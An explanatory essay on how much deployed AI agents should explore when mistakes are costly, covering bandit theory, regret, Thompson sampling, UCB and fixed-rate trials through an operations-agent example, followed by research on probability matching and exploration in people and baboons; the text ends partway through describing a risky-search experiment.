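# How Much Deployed AI Agents Should Explore When Mistakes Are Costly

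## What does it mean for a deployed agent to explore?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, uses this working definition. A deployed agent, unlike one in training or a test, takes actions with real effects for real users. Exploration means acting partly to learn, while accepting a worse expected result now. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on present evidence. An agent that only exploits can keep using a mediocre method indefinitely because it never tries a better one, but an agent that explores makes mistakes, and someone bears the consequences.

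The study of this conflict predates AI. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces it to medical trials, where doctors wanted to collect useful data while harming as few patients as possible, and to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, which introduced the rule now called Thompson sampling.

### An agent with two repairs

Suppose a company uses an operations agent for its overnight sales data processing, and a job keeps running out of memory and crashing. The agent's standard repair, rerunning the job on a larger machine, works 70% of the time. When it doesn't work, an engineer fixes the job by hand in the morning and the sales report comes out late. The agent could also try a new repair, splitting the job's input into smaller batches, but nobody knows whether that would work 90% of the time, 40%, or at some other rate.

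Companies already sell products that do some or all of this work. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) compares eight of them as of mid-2026 and describes repair as a loop of eight stages: detect the failure, triage it, diagnose the cause, plan a repair, approve it, carry it out, verify that the system has recovered, and record the episode for next time. The choice between the two repairs is made in the planning stage.

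Reduced to essentials, it is a bandit problem: a repeated choice among actions in which the agent sees only the result of the action it took. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of 1996, put an agent in a room with several such machines and a fixed number of pulls. Each machine pays out at its own rate, and the agent does not know the rates. For the operations agent each repair is a machine and each failed job is a pull. The reward, the number that scores the result, is 1 if the job then runs and 0 if it doesn't. Rerunning on a larger machine is the default action, the established one whose performance the company knows and accepts. (Many papers call it the baseline.)

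The horizon is the number of future decisions in which the agent can use something it learns now. If the company expects 200 more memory failures before it replaces the whole system, a finding about memory has a horizon of 200 decisions. Other failures, such as those caused by a renamed column, don't lengthen this horizon because the finding doesn't help fix them.

Regret is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. For T rounds Slivkins writes it as

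R(T) = μ\* · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where a₁ to a_T are the actions the agent took, μ(a) is the average reward of action a, and μ\* is the average reward of the best action. Suppose the new repair really works 80% of the time. An agent that never tries it loses a tenth of a job per failure, and after 200 failures its regret is 20 jobs. Suppose instead that the new repair works 40% of the time. Then the agent that never tries it has no regret at all, while one that tries it on ten jobs before giving up has a regret of 10 × 0.3, or 3 jobs. The agent has to choose without knowing which of these situations it is in. With only five failures left, ignoring the better repair would cost half a job, and there would be little to explore for. Kaelbling and colleagues put it generally: the longer the game, the more an agent loses by settling early on an inferior machine, and the more it should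 explore.

Luck does not affect regret. If the agent picks the better repair and the job still fails, the sales report is late but the regret for that round is zero. The agent cannot calculate its regret from a log, because the formula requires the true averages, which it does not know. Regret is instead a measure for people who analyse methods. It suits deployment because it counts a mistake the same whenever it happens. Kaelbling and colleagues contrast it with theories that give the learner a practice period in which mistakes do not count. A deployed agent has no such period, because even its first trial affects a real sales report.

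The agent does have a record of successes and failures, but a short record is weak evidence. A confidence interval is a range around an observed average, produced by a method that captures the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. The interval narrows as results accumulate. Seven successes in ten tries give a 95% interval of about 40% to 89% for the true success rate, while 700 in 1,000 give one of about 67% to 73%.

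### Three activities that share a name

Researchers use the word "exploration" for three activities that differ a good deal in who bears the cost.

During training, exploring means attempting random or novel actions so that the training process can find better behaviour to reinforce. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), for example, the language model writes out varied high-level strategies and then acts on them. Sampling at a mix of temperatures (the setting for how random a model's output is) keeps the strategies diverse. Mistakes during training should waste only computing time, but an agent exploring on a live website may press a working delete button thousands of times in a night. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on this kind of training, has a fixed rule that a web agent trains on a copy or mock-up of the site, never on the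 live one.

In a trial, a deployed agent takes an action it is uncertain about and sees what happens. For example, the operations agent might split tonight's job into batches, which puts that job at risk.

A check takes time and patience, but it gets information without changing anything that matters. The agent can read the job's log, do a dry run or ask the engineer on duty. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025) describes a more thorough check for almost exactly this case. The agent repairs the failed run on a separate branch of the data, which leaves production untouched. A program then tests the result against an engineer's criteria, and an engineer supervises the merge into the main data. Asking is the most familiar check. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 completed turns, when its programming agent Claude Code stopped of its own accord, 35% of the time it was to offer the user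 a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 11% to get approval.

Some actions that look like checks are really trials. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts agents' tools by whether their effects are reversible, warns that a database query may begin with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, and still change something through a function it calls. Looking around a new environment can also be either a check or a trial. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an agent a budget of steps in an unfamiliar environment before it receives its task, to prevent "premature exploitation", which means acting on prior knowledge before learning how the environment works. The paper tests this idea in simulated households, a simulated science world and a crafting game, where opening every cupboard is harmless,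 but pressing every button on a live payment system would be a series of trials.

The question of how much a deployed agent should explore concerns trials and checks. Exploration during training raises different problems, because nobody is waiting for the jobs it ruins.

### When there is something to gain

Trying an uncertain action teaches the agent something only if it would not have seen the result otherwise. Slivkins gives three examples. A news site that shows a reader one headline learns whether the reader clicks on it, but nothing about the headlines it left out. This is bandit feedback. A shop selling an app learns slightly more, since a customer who buys at $5 would also have bought at $4. An investor who puts a dollar into one share can look up how every other share did that day. This is full feedback, which is also the starting point of Hartline (2026), *The Economics of No-Regret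 Learning Algorithms*. With full feedback, the investor has no reason to buy a doubtful share just to see how it performs. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), collecting informative data and earning reward become competing goals when the learner's own decisions determine which rewards it observes.

The operations agent starts with bandit feedback, because when it reruns a job on a larger machine, it doesn't learn how well running the job in batches would have worked. The company could change that by running the untried repair on a clone of each failed job. According to Eshun and colleagues, Databricks, a data-platform company, announced a product in mid-2026 that tests candidate fixes on cloned data and applies them once a user approves. To the extent that the clone behaves like the original, the agent sees both results and doesn't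 need to try the other repair on a real job.

The agent must also be able to reuse what it learns. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) treats exploration as an investment. Pulling an uncertain machine gives up some expected reward today, but if that machine turns out to be better, the agent gains on every later pull. On the last failed job before the company replaces the system, the agent has no later jobs to apply the lesson to, so the new repair is worth only its chance of fixing that one job.

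An agent built on a language model may also fail to retain what it learns from exploring. Many of these agents run on a model whose weights stay fixed during deployment. As *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) points out, past experience can then affect a decision only through the context, which is the text the model receives for that decision. An agent that begins each night with an empty context could try the batch repair 50 times and have no record of those attempts on the 51st, so somebody has to build it a memory. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that IBM has put into its own agent products. It extracts one to three short lessons from each of the agent's runs, merges them into guidelines, and supplies some or all of the guidelines on later tasks.

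A shared memory lengthens the horizon. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights and an external memory later solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had not solved before, and its stored lessons also helped other models. If ten of a company's agents share one memory, a trial by any of them informs the future decisions of all ten, while any resulting delay or error still affects only the job where the trial took place.

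### Three kinds of mistake

In the room of slot machines that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, a bad pull wastes that pull and does no other harm. Hartline's basic model is stateless, which means that an action affects only the reward in its own round. Real trials can go wrong in worse ways, and a method of exploring that is sensible for one kind of mistake can be reckless for another.

Some mistakes are small and repeatable. Someone tries a new route to work and arrives ten minutes late. The operations agent tries batches, the job fails, and an engineer fixes it in the morning. Later successes can make up for these losses, so it is reasonable to judge the agent by its total reward, as regret does. But the losses stay small only if someone notices them. In the short piece *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, Kaffes, a systems researcher at Columbia, worries most about errors that agents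 make quietly, quickly and at scale, and that people may take hours or days to spot. If the batch repair drops one sale in a hundred but the job still reports success, the agent will score that as a reward of 1 and use the same repair again.

When an agent has a limit, every action must stay within it, and a breach is a mistake even if the agent's total is good. For example, the company's sales jobs might share a database with its payment system, under a rule that no repair may use more than a fifth of the database's capacity. A repair that uses half of it delays customers' payments, however well the agent has done that month.

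An irrecoverable mistake is one that no later good performance can make up for, such as wiping an old phone without realizing it holds the only copies of the family photographs. The operations agent could make a similar mistake by deleting files that look temporary but are the only record of the day's sales. Deployed agents have deleted data that their owners needed.

The kind of mistake a command risks depends on the system it runs in. With a good backup, deleting the sales record sets people back an hour. But restoring a backup can erase work done since it was saved. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent editing a file and another writer then changing a separate paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the other writer's change.

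An agent can sometimes recover from a mistake even when it can't undo the action. It can't unsend an email that gave a customer the wrong delivery date, but it can send another with the right one. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) therefore classes a sent email as compensable, along with a booked ticket that can be cancelled for a fee. It reserves "irreversible" for cases such as a settled payment or the deletion of unique data without a backup. Anthropic, however, counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi count any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible too.

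Estimates of how common irreversible actions are differ widely. Anthropic found that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible, whereas Waghmare and Sufi labeled 115 of 536 tools (21.5%) irreversible. Anthropic measured what agents did, while Waghmare and Sufi measured what their tools would let them do, so both figures can be right. Both are also uncertain, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and when Sufi reviewed a sample of the tool labels with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched and 67 came out more severe. Even at 0.8%, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day takes about eight irreversible actions.

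## Why would choosing in proportion to probability be a good way to explore?

If mistakes are small and repeatable, an agent can take the action it favours most of the time and try others occasionally. It could choose each action in proportion to a probability, but the result depends heavily on which probability it uses. Probability matching means choosing each option as often as it succeeds. Thompson sampling means choosing each action with the probability, on present evidence, that it is the best one. The two are easy to confuse, and *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) even classes Thompson sampling among "randomized probability matching algorithms". But Thompson sampling chooses worse actions less and less often over time, whereas probability matching keeps choosing them indefinitely.

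### Copying how often an option pays

Suppose every crash has one of two causes. In 70% of cases the job needs more memory, and in the other 30% an input file is corrupt. The agent can't tell which, and the repair for one doesn't fix the other. An agent that always applies the memory repair fixes 70% of the jobs. Always choosing the option most likely to work is called maximising.

An agent that matches probabilities applies the memory repair to 70% of crashes and the file repair to 30%. It fixes a job only when its choice happens to coincide with the cause, and the chance of that is

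0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

So it loses 0.12 of a job per crash compared with maximising, or 120 extra failures per 1,000. If the better option is right with probability p, the loss per choice is

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is zero when p is 0.5 or 1, and largest at p = 0.75, where the agent loses one job in eight.

More experience doesn't reduce the loss. The agent in this example already knows how common each cause is, so applying the file repair teaches it nothing, and after 10,000 crashes it still applies that repair 30% of the time. (People often choose this way in experiments too.)

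### Matching the chance of being best

Thompson sampling began as a way to choose between medical treatments when there are few results for either. Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, developed ways to calculate how likely it is that one treatment is better than another from such small samples. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, restated the proposal that went with the calculation. A doctor would use each treatment in proportion to the probability that it is the better one, instead of treating both alike up to a certain point and then rejecting one entirely. If that probability is P for one treatment and Q = 1 − P for the other, the chance of using the first when it is worse is P × Q. The chance of the opposite error is the same, so the total risk of using the worse treatment is 2PQ.

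On any single choice, this is no better than probability matching. If P is 0.7, the patient gets the worse treatment with probability 0.42, against 0.30 if the doctor simply used the favourite, the same 0.12 difference as before. But P depends on the evidence so far, so it changes with each new result. As the evidence for one treatment grows stronger, P approaches 1 and the extra risk shrinks toward zero.

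Thompson tried the method with ball bearings, some dulled with copper sulphate, in a triangular cardboard box. The order in which the shaken balls lined up determined which treatment to use next. In four simulated runs of 40 trials each, one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time. Thompson used the useless one 5, 9, 7 and 5 times, compared with 20 times under an even split.

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2018), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe the modern version for actions that either succeed or fail. For each action the agent keeps a Beta distribution, a curve over all success rates from 0 to 1 that is higher where the rate is more plausible. Two numbers, α and β, fix its shape. Before any evidence both are usually 1, which makes the curve flat: every success rate is equally plausible. This starting assumption is a uniform prior. Each success adds 1 to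 α and each failure adds 1 to β, and the curve narrows around α/(α + β). At every decision the agent

1. draws one random success rate from each action's curve,
2. takes the action with the highest draw, and
3. adds the result to that action's α or β.

Take the operations agent again, and suppose the company has so many records of rerunning jobs on a larger machine that it can treat the 70% success rate as exact. The draw for that default is then always 0.70, and the agent tries the new batch repair whenever the draw for the new repair comes out higher. The chance of that depends on the new repair's record:

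| Record of the new repair | Distribution | Chance of trying it next |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | Beta(1, 1) | 0.30 |
| One failure | Beta(1, 2) | 0.09 |
| Two failures | Beta(1, 3) | 0.027 |
| Three failures | Beta(1, 4) | 0.0081 |
| One success | Beta(2, 1) | 0.51 |
| One success, one failure | Beta(2, 2) | 0.22 |
| Two successes | Beta(3, 1) | 0.66 |

Each consecutive failure of the new repair multiplies the agent's chance of trying it again by 0.3. If the repair never works, the agent waits about 3 jobs on average before the first trial, then 11 before the next, then 37, then 123. Over 200 failed jobs it makes about four trials and loses just under three jobs that the default would have fixed. The chance never reaches zero, so a run of bad luck doesn't permanently rule out a good repair. A repair that works 80% of the time has a 1 in 25 chance of failing its first two trials, and even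 then the agent will probably try it again.

A greedy agent, which only exploits, would never try the new repair, because the flat curve's average is 0.5 and the default scores 0.7. Russo and colleagues simulated a related problem 10,000 times, with three actions that worked 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The greedy agent sometimes settled permanently on a worse action because that action had succeeded early. By the thousandth decision, Thompson sampling was choosing the best action in the vast majority of runs.

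The agent must draw a plausible success rate for each option, and Russo and colleagues warn against drawing a plausible outcome instead. Drawing outcomes would bring back probability matching. Suppose the agent knows that one repair works 70% of the time and another 30%. If it imagined one success or failure for each, chose the repair that succeeded, and tossed a coin when they tied, it would choose the better repair 70% of the time, no matter how long its record. If it draws success rates, it gets 0.7 and 0.3 every time and always chooses the better repair.

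The 30% chance of a first trial comes entirely from the uniform prior, and a company may have better information. If its past experience with untested repairs is as discouraging as three failures and no successes, the agent can start from Beta(1, 4) and try the new repair on fewer than one job in 100. In simulations by Russo and colleagues, a uniform prior raised regret when the actions came from a population with mostly low success rates. Someone has to choose the prior and keep the counts, though Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, had language models do a version of this in words.

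### How regret grows

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved a limit on how cheap exploration can be. As Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, restate it, the limit covers every method whose regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of decisions T, whatever the true success rates. In the long run, such a method must take an inferior action a at least about

ln T / K(μₐ, μ\*)

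times on average, where μₐ is that action's success rate and μ\* is the best action's. The quantity

K(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

measures how easily results can distinguish a success rate of p from one of q. It is large when the rates are far apart.

Suppose the new repair works 40% of the time. K(0.4, 0.7) is about 0.19, so in the long run each tenfold increase in the number of failed jobs, whether from 1,000 to 10,000 or from 10,000 to 100,000, requires about 12 more trials, at a loss of 3.6 jobs. Under probability matching, the total loss would instead grow tenfold each time.

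Thompson sampling had no comparable guarantee for nearly 80 years, until Agrawal and Goyal proved that its regret is logarithmic. For two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ, they showed that expected regret is at most of the order of ln T/Δ + 1/Δ³. Kaufmann and colleagues then proved that with success-or-failure rewards and a uniform prior, Thompson sampling reaches the Lai–Robbins limit as T grows, so in that sense no method can do better.

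The formula is less informative when two actions are nearly equal. If the new repair works 65% of the time, the formula gives about 400 trials and a loss of 20 jobs for each tenfold increase in jobs. But an agent with 200 failures left to repair can lose at most 200 × 0.05, or 10 jobs, even if it uses the worse repair every time, so the formula can exaggerate the danger of a slightly worse repair compared with a bad one. Agrawal and Goyal's follow-up, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), gives a bound that holds however close the actions are. With N actions, expected regret is at most of the order of √(N T ln T). This grows faster than a logarithm, but the loss per decision still shrinks towards zero.

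These guarantees rest on assumptions that may not hold for a deployed agent. Agrawal and Goyal assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that each action's rewards come independently from a distribution that never changes, and that the agent sees each result at once. But success rates do change. For example, a larger machine may stop being enough as the company's sales data grows. Russo and colleagues suggest discarding or discounting old results so that the agent stays uncertain enough to keep exploring, but no method can bring the loss per decision down to zero when success rates keep changing.

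The limit on rewards matters more when mistakes are costly. A company can fit a large loss into the range from 0 to 1 by dividing every reward by the size of the largest loss. The bound then holds for the rescaled numbers, and converting back to real money multiplies it by the same factor. This doesn't work if losses have no upper limit. The bound also applies only to an average total, which can be small even if a single trial is disastrous.

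### Fixed-rate trials and upper confidence bounds

A simpler way to explore is to experiment at a fixed rate. In the standard version, ε-greedy, the agent usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. With two repairs and ε = 0.1, the operations agent keeps using the worse one on 5% of jobs, even long after it has enough evidence to tell which is worse. If that repair works 40% of the time and the default works 70%, an average of 15 more repairs fail per 1,000 jobs than if the agent always used the default.

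Random exploration also wastes trials on actions that are very unlikely to be best. Russo and colleagues give the example of an agent that has tried one action 1,000 times with 600 successes, another 1,000 times with 400 successes, and a third five times with two successes. Fixed-rate exploration tries the last two equally often, though the second has almost no chance of being best. Thompson sampling chooses the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. Lowering the exploration rate over time can help. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* simulates a shop choosing which of six products to stock and reports that a rate of 9/(9 + t) at decision t beat any constant rate, but Thompson sampling beat both.

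Upper-confidence-bound rules, or UCB rules, replace the randomness with optimism. For each action the agent calculates an upper confidence bound, the highest average reward that is still plausible given the results so far, and it takes the action with the highest bound. In a common version called UCB1 the bound is

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the current decision and n is how often the agent has tried that action. An untried action has an infinite bound, so the agent tries everything at least once. With more trials the added term shrinks, and an action stays in use only if its average is good.

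UCB1 has logarithmic regret too, but its optimism can lead to many failed trials over a short horizon. If the new repair never works and the default is known to work 70% of the time, UCB1 tries the new repair 22 times in 200 jobs, compared with about four for Thompson sampling. Much of the difference comes from UCB1's wide margin, and versions with tighter margins also reach the Lai–Robbins limit. When Russo and colleagues simulated a recommender that picks 10 items out of 50, Thompson sampling had a total regret of 183, compared with 711 for a UCB rule with the standard margin. Cutting the margin to a tenth reduced the UCB rule's regret to 160, but finding the right margin took a search that a deployed agent could not run on real users.

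Some exploration has to come from either randomness or the passage of time. Russo and colleagues show why with a problem much like the operations agent's, in which one action is known to succeed half the time and the other succeeds either three quarters or a quarter of the time. Consider an agent whose choice depends only on its current beliefs, with no randomness. If it ever chooses the known action, it learns nothing, so its beliefs stay the same and it keeps choosing that action forever, even if the other is better. If it never chooses the known action, it keeps using the other even when that one is worse. Thompson sampling avoids this by randomising, and UCB1 avoids it because ln t keeps growing, which slowly raises the bound of a neglected action until the agent tries it again.

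Randomness also makes agents that share a memory less likely to all make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten jobs run out of memory on the same night, before anyone has tried the batch repair. Ten agents following UCB1 would all try it, because they have the same record and make the same calculation. Ten agents using Thompson sampling would make independent draws, and on average three of them would try it. If the repair turned out to be useless, the other seven jobs would still have had their usual chance of being fixed. In some experiments, Thompson sampling coped better than other methods when results arrived late. Agrawal and Goyal suggest a similar explanation, that a randomised rule is unlikely to repeat one bad decision throughout the delay.

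### When one error costs far more than another

Thompson's total risk, 2PQ, is the probability of using the worse treatment, regardless of how much worse it is. For two repairs that at worst make a report late, ignoring the size of the loss does little harm, because the possible losses are all about equal.

Now suppose the default scores 0 and an untried action either always gains 1, with probability 10%, or always loses 100, with probability 90%. Its expected reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 100, or −89.9. Thompson sampling nevertheless tries it 10% of the time, because there is a 10% chance that it is the better action. That rate would be the same whether the possible loss were 1 or a million.

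The example depends on the agent being unsure which kind of action it has. If the agent knew that every use of the action carried those odds, it would know that the average was −89.9, and Thompson sampling would never choose the action. But this dangerous kind of uncertainty is common, as when files look temporary but may not be.

One trial settles the question here. The agent makes it after ten decisions on average and is almost certain to make it within 200. The expected gain is at most 20, from a 10% chance of gaining 1 on each of the 200 decisions, but the expected loss from the trial is 90. A UCB rule is no safer, since it scores an action by the best result that is still plausible. Random trials at a fixed rate also ignore the size of the loss.

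As a partial remedy, Russo and colleagues suggest letting the agent choose only among actions whose expected reward is above a floor. Any floor near zero would rule out the action that averages −89.9. But a floor on the average can still allow an action that carries a small risk of disaster. An action with a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 40 passes, because its expected reward is 0.59. The floor can also rule out harmless experiments. If the company requires an expected success rate of at least 60%, the agent cannot try the new repair, whose expected rate under a uniform prior is 50%. Evidence about the repair would then have to come from elsewhere, such as trials of a similar repair or a test on a copy of the data.

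Thompson sampling also doesn't adjust for the number of jobs left. It gives the new repair a 30% chance of a first trial whether 200 jobs remain or only one, even though there is no reason to explore on the last job. The problem gets worse when there are many options. Russo and colleagues consider a very large set of actions, each with a fixed reward between 0 and 1. Thompson sampling keeps trying new actions because one better than the best so far almost certainly exists. An agent that accepted any reward of at least 0.95 would find one in about 20 tries and could then stop exploring. This matters for an agent that can invent an almost unlimited number of new repairs.

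Finally, Thompson sampling can pass over the safest way to learn. Suppose a job has crashed from one of 20 equally likely causes, each with its own repair, and the log identifies the cause. Thompson sampling never reads the log, because reading it does not fix the job and so has no chance of being the best action. Instead, it tries repairs one at a time until one works, with nine or ten failures on average. Russo and colleagues describe a problem of this form, in which one action reveals the answer but never earns the top reward.

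## Do people match probabilities, and what does it cost them?

Since the 1940s, psychologists have run versions of an experiment in which a light flashes on the left or the right of a screen, say 70% of the time on the left, and a volunteer guesses the side before each flash. Each flash is independent of the earlier ones, so anyone who notices that left is more common should always guess left. Many people instead guess left only about 70% of the time.

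Matching teaches the volunteer nothing extra about the odds, though it looks like exploration, because the volunteer sees where the light flashes whichever side they guess. With this full feedback and fixed odds, guessing that the light will flash on the right gains nothing. A matcher gets 58% correct, compared with 70% for someone who always guesses that it will flash on the left.

### People and baboons on the same task

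The older studies make species hard to compare, because animals usually worked for food while adult humans often got nothing for a correct answer. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, gave people and Guinea baboons closely matched tasks. The people took part online and earned 2 cents each time they chose the correct coloured shape. One shape was correct on 70% of trials. Some people saw one other shape, correct on the remaining 30%, and others saw two, each correct on 15%. In the table, maximisers are people who chose the 70% shape on at least 94% of their last 60 trials.

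| Length of experiment | Maximisers with two shapes | Maximisers with three shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 240 trials | 5 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 480 trials | 13 of 39 | 26 of 39 |

Even with two shapes, only a minority of people matched the probabilities exactly. In the longer experiment, 11 of 39 people matched, 8 fell between matching and maximising, 6 chose more or less at random, and one could have been either matching or choosing at random. Doubling the practice made little difference.

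Matching also cost people little. In a ten-minute session of 240 trials, a maximiser would earn an average bonus of $3.36 and a matcher about $2.78, or 58 cents less. To test whether even this small loss affected people's choices, Saldana and colleagues ran a version in which errors cost no money. Anyone who chose wrongly saw the correct shape, selected it, and earned the same 1 cent as for a correct first choice. The results were similar, in that most people maximised with three shapes and few did with two.

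The baboons responded very differently. They lived in a group at a French research centre and could enter the testing booths freely. A correct touch earned a pellet of wheat, and a wrong one earned nothing and a three-second wait. Halfway through the 2,400 trials, they were already choosing the better shape more than 95% of the time. By the end, all 20 were maximising, whether they saw two shapes or three. Saldana and colleagues then removed the penalty for errors for the baboons too. Only 2 of the 13 that completed this version maximised. Most of the others kept touching the same place on the screen, whichever shape was there, and made a second touch when they were wrong.

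The penalty for an error changed what baboons did, while a penalty of 2 cents had no visible effect on people, though larger stakes may well have one. Saldana and colleagues cite Vulkan's review *An economist's perspective on probability matching* (2000) among the evidence that rewards and longer practice move people toward maximising. They also cite Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy's *A re-examination of probability matching and rational choice* (2002), in which large proportions of participants ended up maximising when given large payments, regular feedback and extensive training. According to Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, people predict better when they both gain from correct choices and lose from wrong ones than when they only gain or only lose.

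### Why people match

The most influential explanation for matching is that people are looking for a pattern. In *The smart potential behind probability matching* (2008), Gaissmaier and Schooler found that people who matched when the sequence was random tended to do better once it contained a pattern. The results with three shapes fit this explanation. A third shape adds possible patterns and gives people more to remember, so they may give up the search sooner and settle for the best shape. People also maximise more often when researchers tell them the sequence is random.

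A simulation shows how such a habit could arise. Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, evolved small neural networks for 1,000 generations to predict a repeating string of 0s and 1s, two thirds of them 1s. Networks that evolved with short strings learned to predict them almost perfectly. Networks that evolved with strings too long to learn ended up always predicting 1. When Feher da Silva and Baldo shuffled the digits, the networks that had learned a pattern got about 56% right, as a matcher would, while those that always predicted 1 still got 67%.

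Finding a pattern therefore raises accuracy by 33 percentage points, from 67% to 100%, while matching on a random sequence lowers it by only about 11 points. If a searcher finds every pattern immediately, searching raises accuracy overall when more than one sequence in four has a pattern. However, the networks evolved without any random sequences, so they had no chance to learn when to stop searching.

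The psychologists Koehler and James questioned this account because people don't need to match while they search for a pattern. They could keep guessing the more likely side until they found one, and with full feedback they would see the same sequence either way. Matching may even slow the search. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning predictive statistics from temporal sequences*, trained people over many days to predict the next of four unfamiliar symbols, which in the harder sequences depended on the one or two symbols before it. People who picked the most likely symbol learned these harder sequences faster than people who tried to match the probabilities of all the symbols.

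Koehler and James favour a simpler explanation, that matching is a quick intuition. Someone about to roll a die with seven green faces and three red ones expects about seven greens in ten rolls, and so predicts seven greens and three reds. In *Probability matching and strategy availability* (2010), they found that more people maximised when the strategy was described to them. Even people who had matched could say afterwards that maximising was better. The intuition explains why people match when they make all their predictions at once and so have no sequence to search for patterns. But Feher da Silva and colleagues point out that most of the evidence comes from tasks that don't show people the result after each prediction. The intuition also doesn't obviously explain why people maximise more with three shapes than with two.

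Feher da Silva and colleagues tried to measure how much each cause contributes. They had 84 young adults guess 300 times whether a ball would appear on the left or the right, with odds of 70 to 30. Over the last 100 trials people chose the commoner side 77% of the time on average. The researchers then fitted a learning model with settings for pattern search, forgetting, recency (giving extra weight to recent results) and exploration, and simulated what would happen without some of them:

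| Simulated participants | Choices of the commoner side, last 100 trials |
|---|---|
| As fitted | 76% |
| Without pattern search | 82% |
| Without recency | 89% |
| Without exploration | 94% |

By this estimate, 85% of people searched for patterns, but only simple ones involving the last one or two outcomes, and the search hurt their performance little. Giving more weight to recent outcomes hurt it more. If someone discounts past results by 5% per trial, a result loses 92% of its weight after 50 trials. This is sensible when the odds are changing, but here it wasted useful information because the odds were fixed.

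The figure for exploration needs more caution because the model counts any randomness in choosing as exploration, so a bored or careless person would look like an explorer. The simulation shows that random choices lowered performance, but not that people made them in order to learn. Feher da Silva and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about how the outcomes arise may lead people to explore even when exploring can't uncover anything useful.

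There is also an evolutionary account. Suppose one choice lets an animal reproduce in 70% of seasons and the other only in the remaining 30%. If every animal makes the first choice, the first bad season wipes out the population. If a fraction f makes the first choice and the rest make the second, long-run growth depends on

0.7 ln f + 0.3 ln(1 − f)

which is largest when f = 0.7. Matching is then best for the population, even though each animal would have better odds by maximising. Brennan and Lo proposed an explanation of this kind in *The origin of behavior* (2011). The logarithms come from multiplication, because each generation's size is a multiple of the last. In a prediction task the rewards simply add up, and there is no season that ends everything. Saldana and colleagues also object that hedging doesn't explain why baboons and young children tend to maximise, or why people do so more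 with a third shape.

None of the four explanations accounts for all the results. The evidence best fits a mixture, in which people are unsure how the sequence works, test ideas about it, rely on recent outcomes and choose somewhat erratically.

### When people have something to learn

People explore more sensibly when trying an option actually reveals something. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) had 31 students play 320 short games, each with two slot machines that gave between 1 and 100 points. In ordinary bandit problems, people play the better machine more and so learn more about it, which makes it hard to tell whether they later choose a machine for its reward or for information. To separate the two, the researchers dictated the first four plays, in some games assigning one play of one machine and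 three of the other. The student then had either one free choice or six.

Students chose the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices left than when they had one. With six left, they picked it half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower. Wilson and colleagues call this directed exploration, because it favors the option students know less about. Students also chose more randomly with six choices left, which the researchers call random exploration. Of the 30 students in the analysis, 25 showed more directed exploration in the longer games and 28 showed more random exploration.

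The students valued information more than an optimal player would, and they chose partly at random, which an optimal player of this game would not do at all. But *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* points out that in real problems, optimal choices are usually impossible to compute, and that well-tuned randomness can come close to them.

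People can also explore when they have no need to. In *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning*, Nussenbaum and Daw (2024) had 163 adults pick apples from two trees, trying to get the largest. In half the blocks, each free choice also revealed the apple that the other tree would have given, so trying the less familiar tree gave no extra information. People still chose it more often when they had four choices left than when they had one.

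One possible reason is that people learn more from results they have experienced. Apples from the tree they hadn't chosen influenced their later choices only about three quarters as much as apples from the tree they had chosen. If people take this into account, trying the unfamiliar tree themselves has some value. People who learned more from the unchosen apples also cut back their exploration more when they could see both results. Nussenbaum and Daw offer other explanations too, such as a habit of exploring whenever many choices remain.

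In all these games, a bad choice loses a few points. Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018) added a more serious penalty in *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments*. In their first experiment, 61 people chose among 21 positions on a line, where neighbouring positions gave similar rewards. Each round allowed up to ten choices and began with one safe position already revealed. A reward below a red line ended the round at once, so the person could earn nothing more in it.

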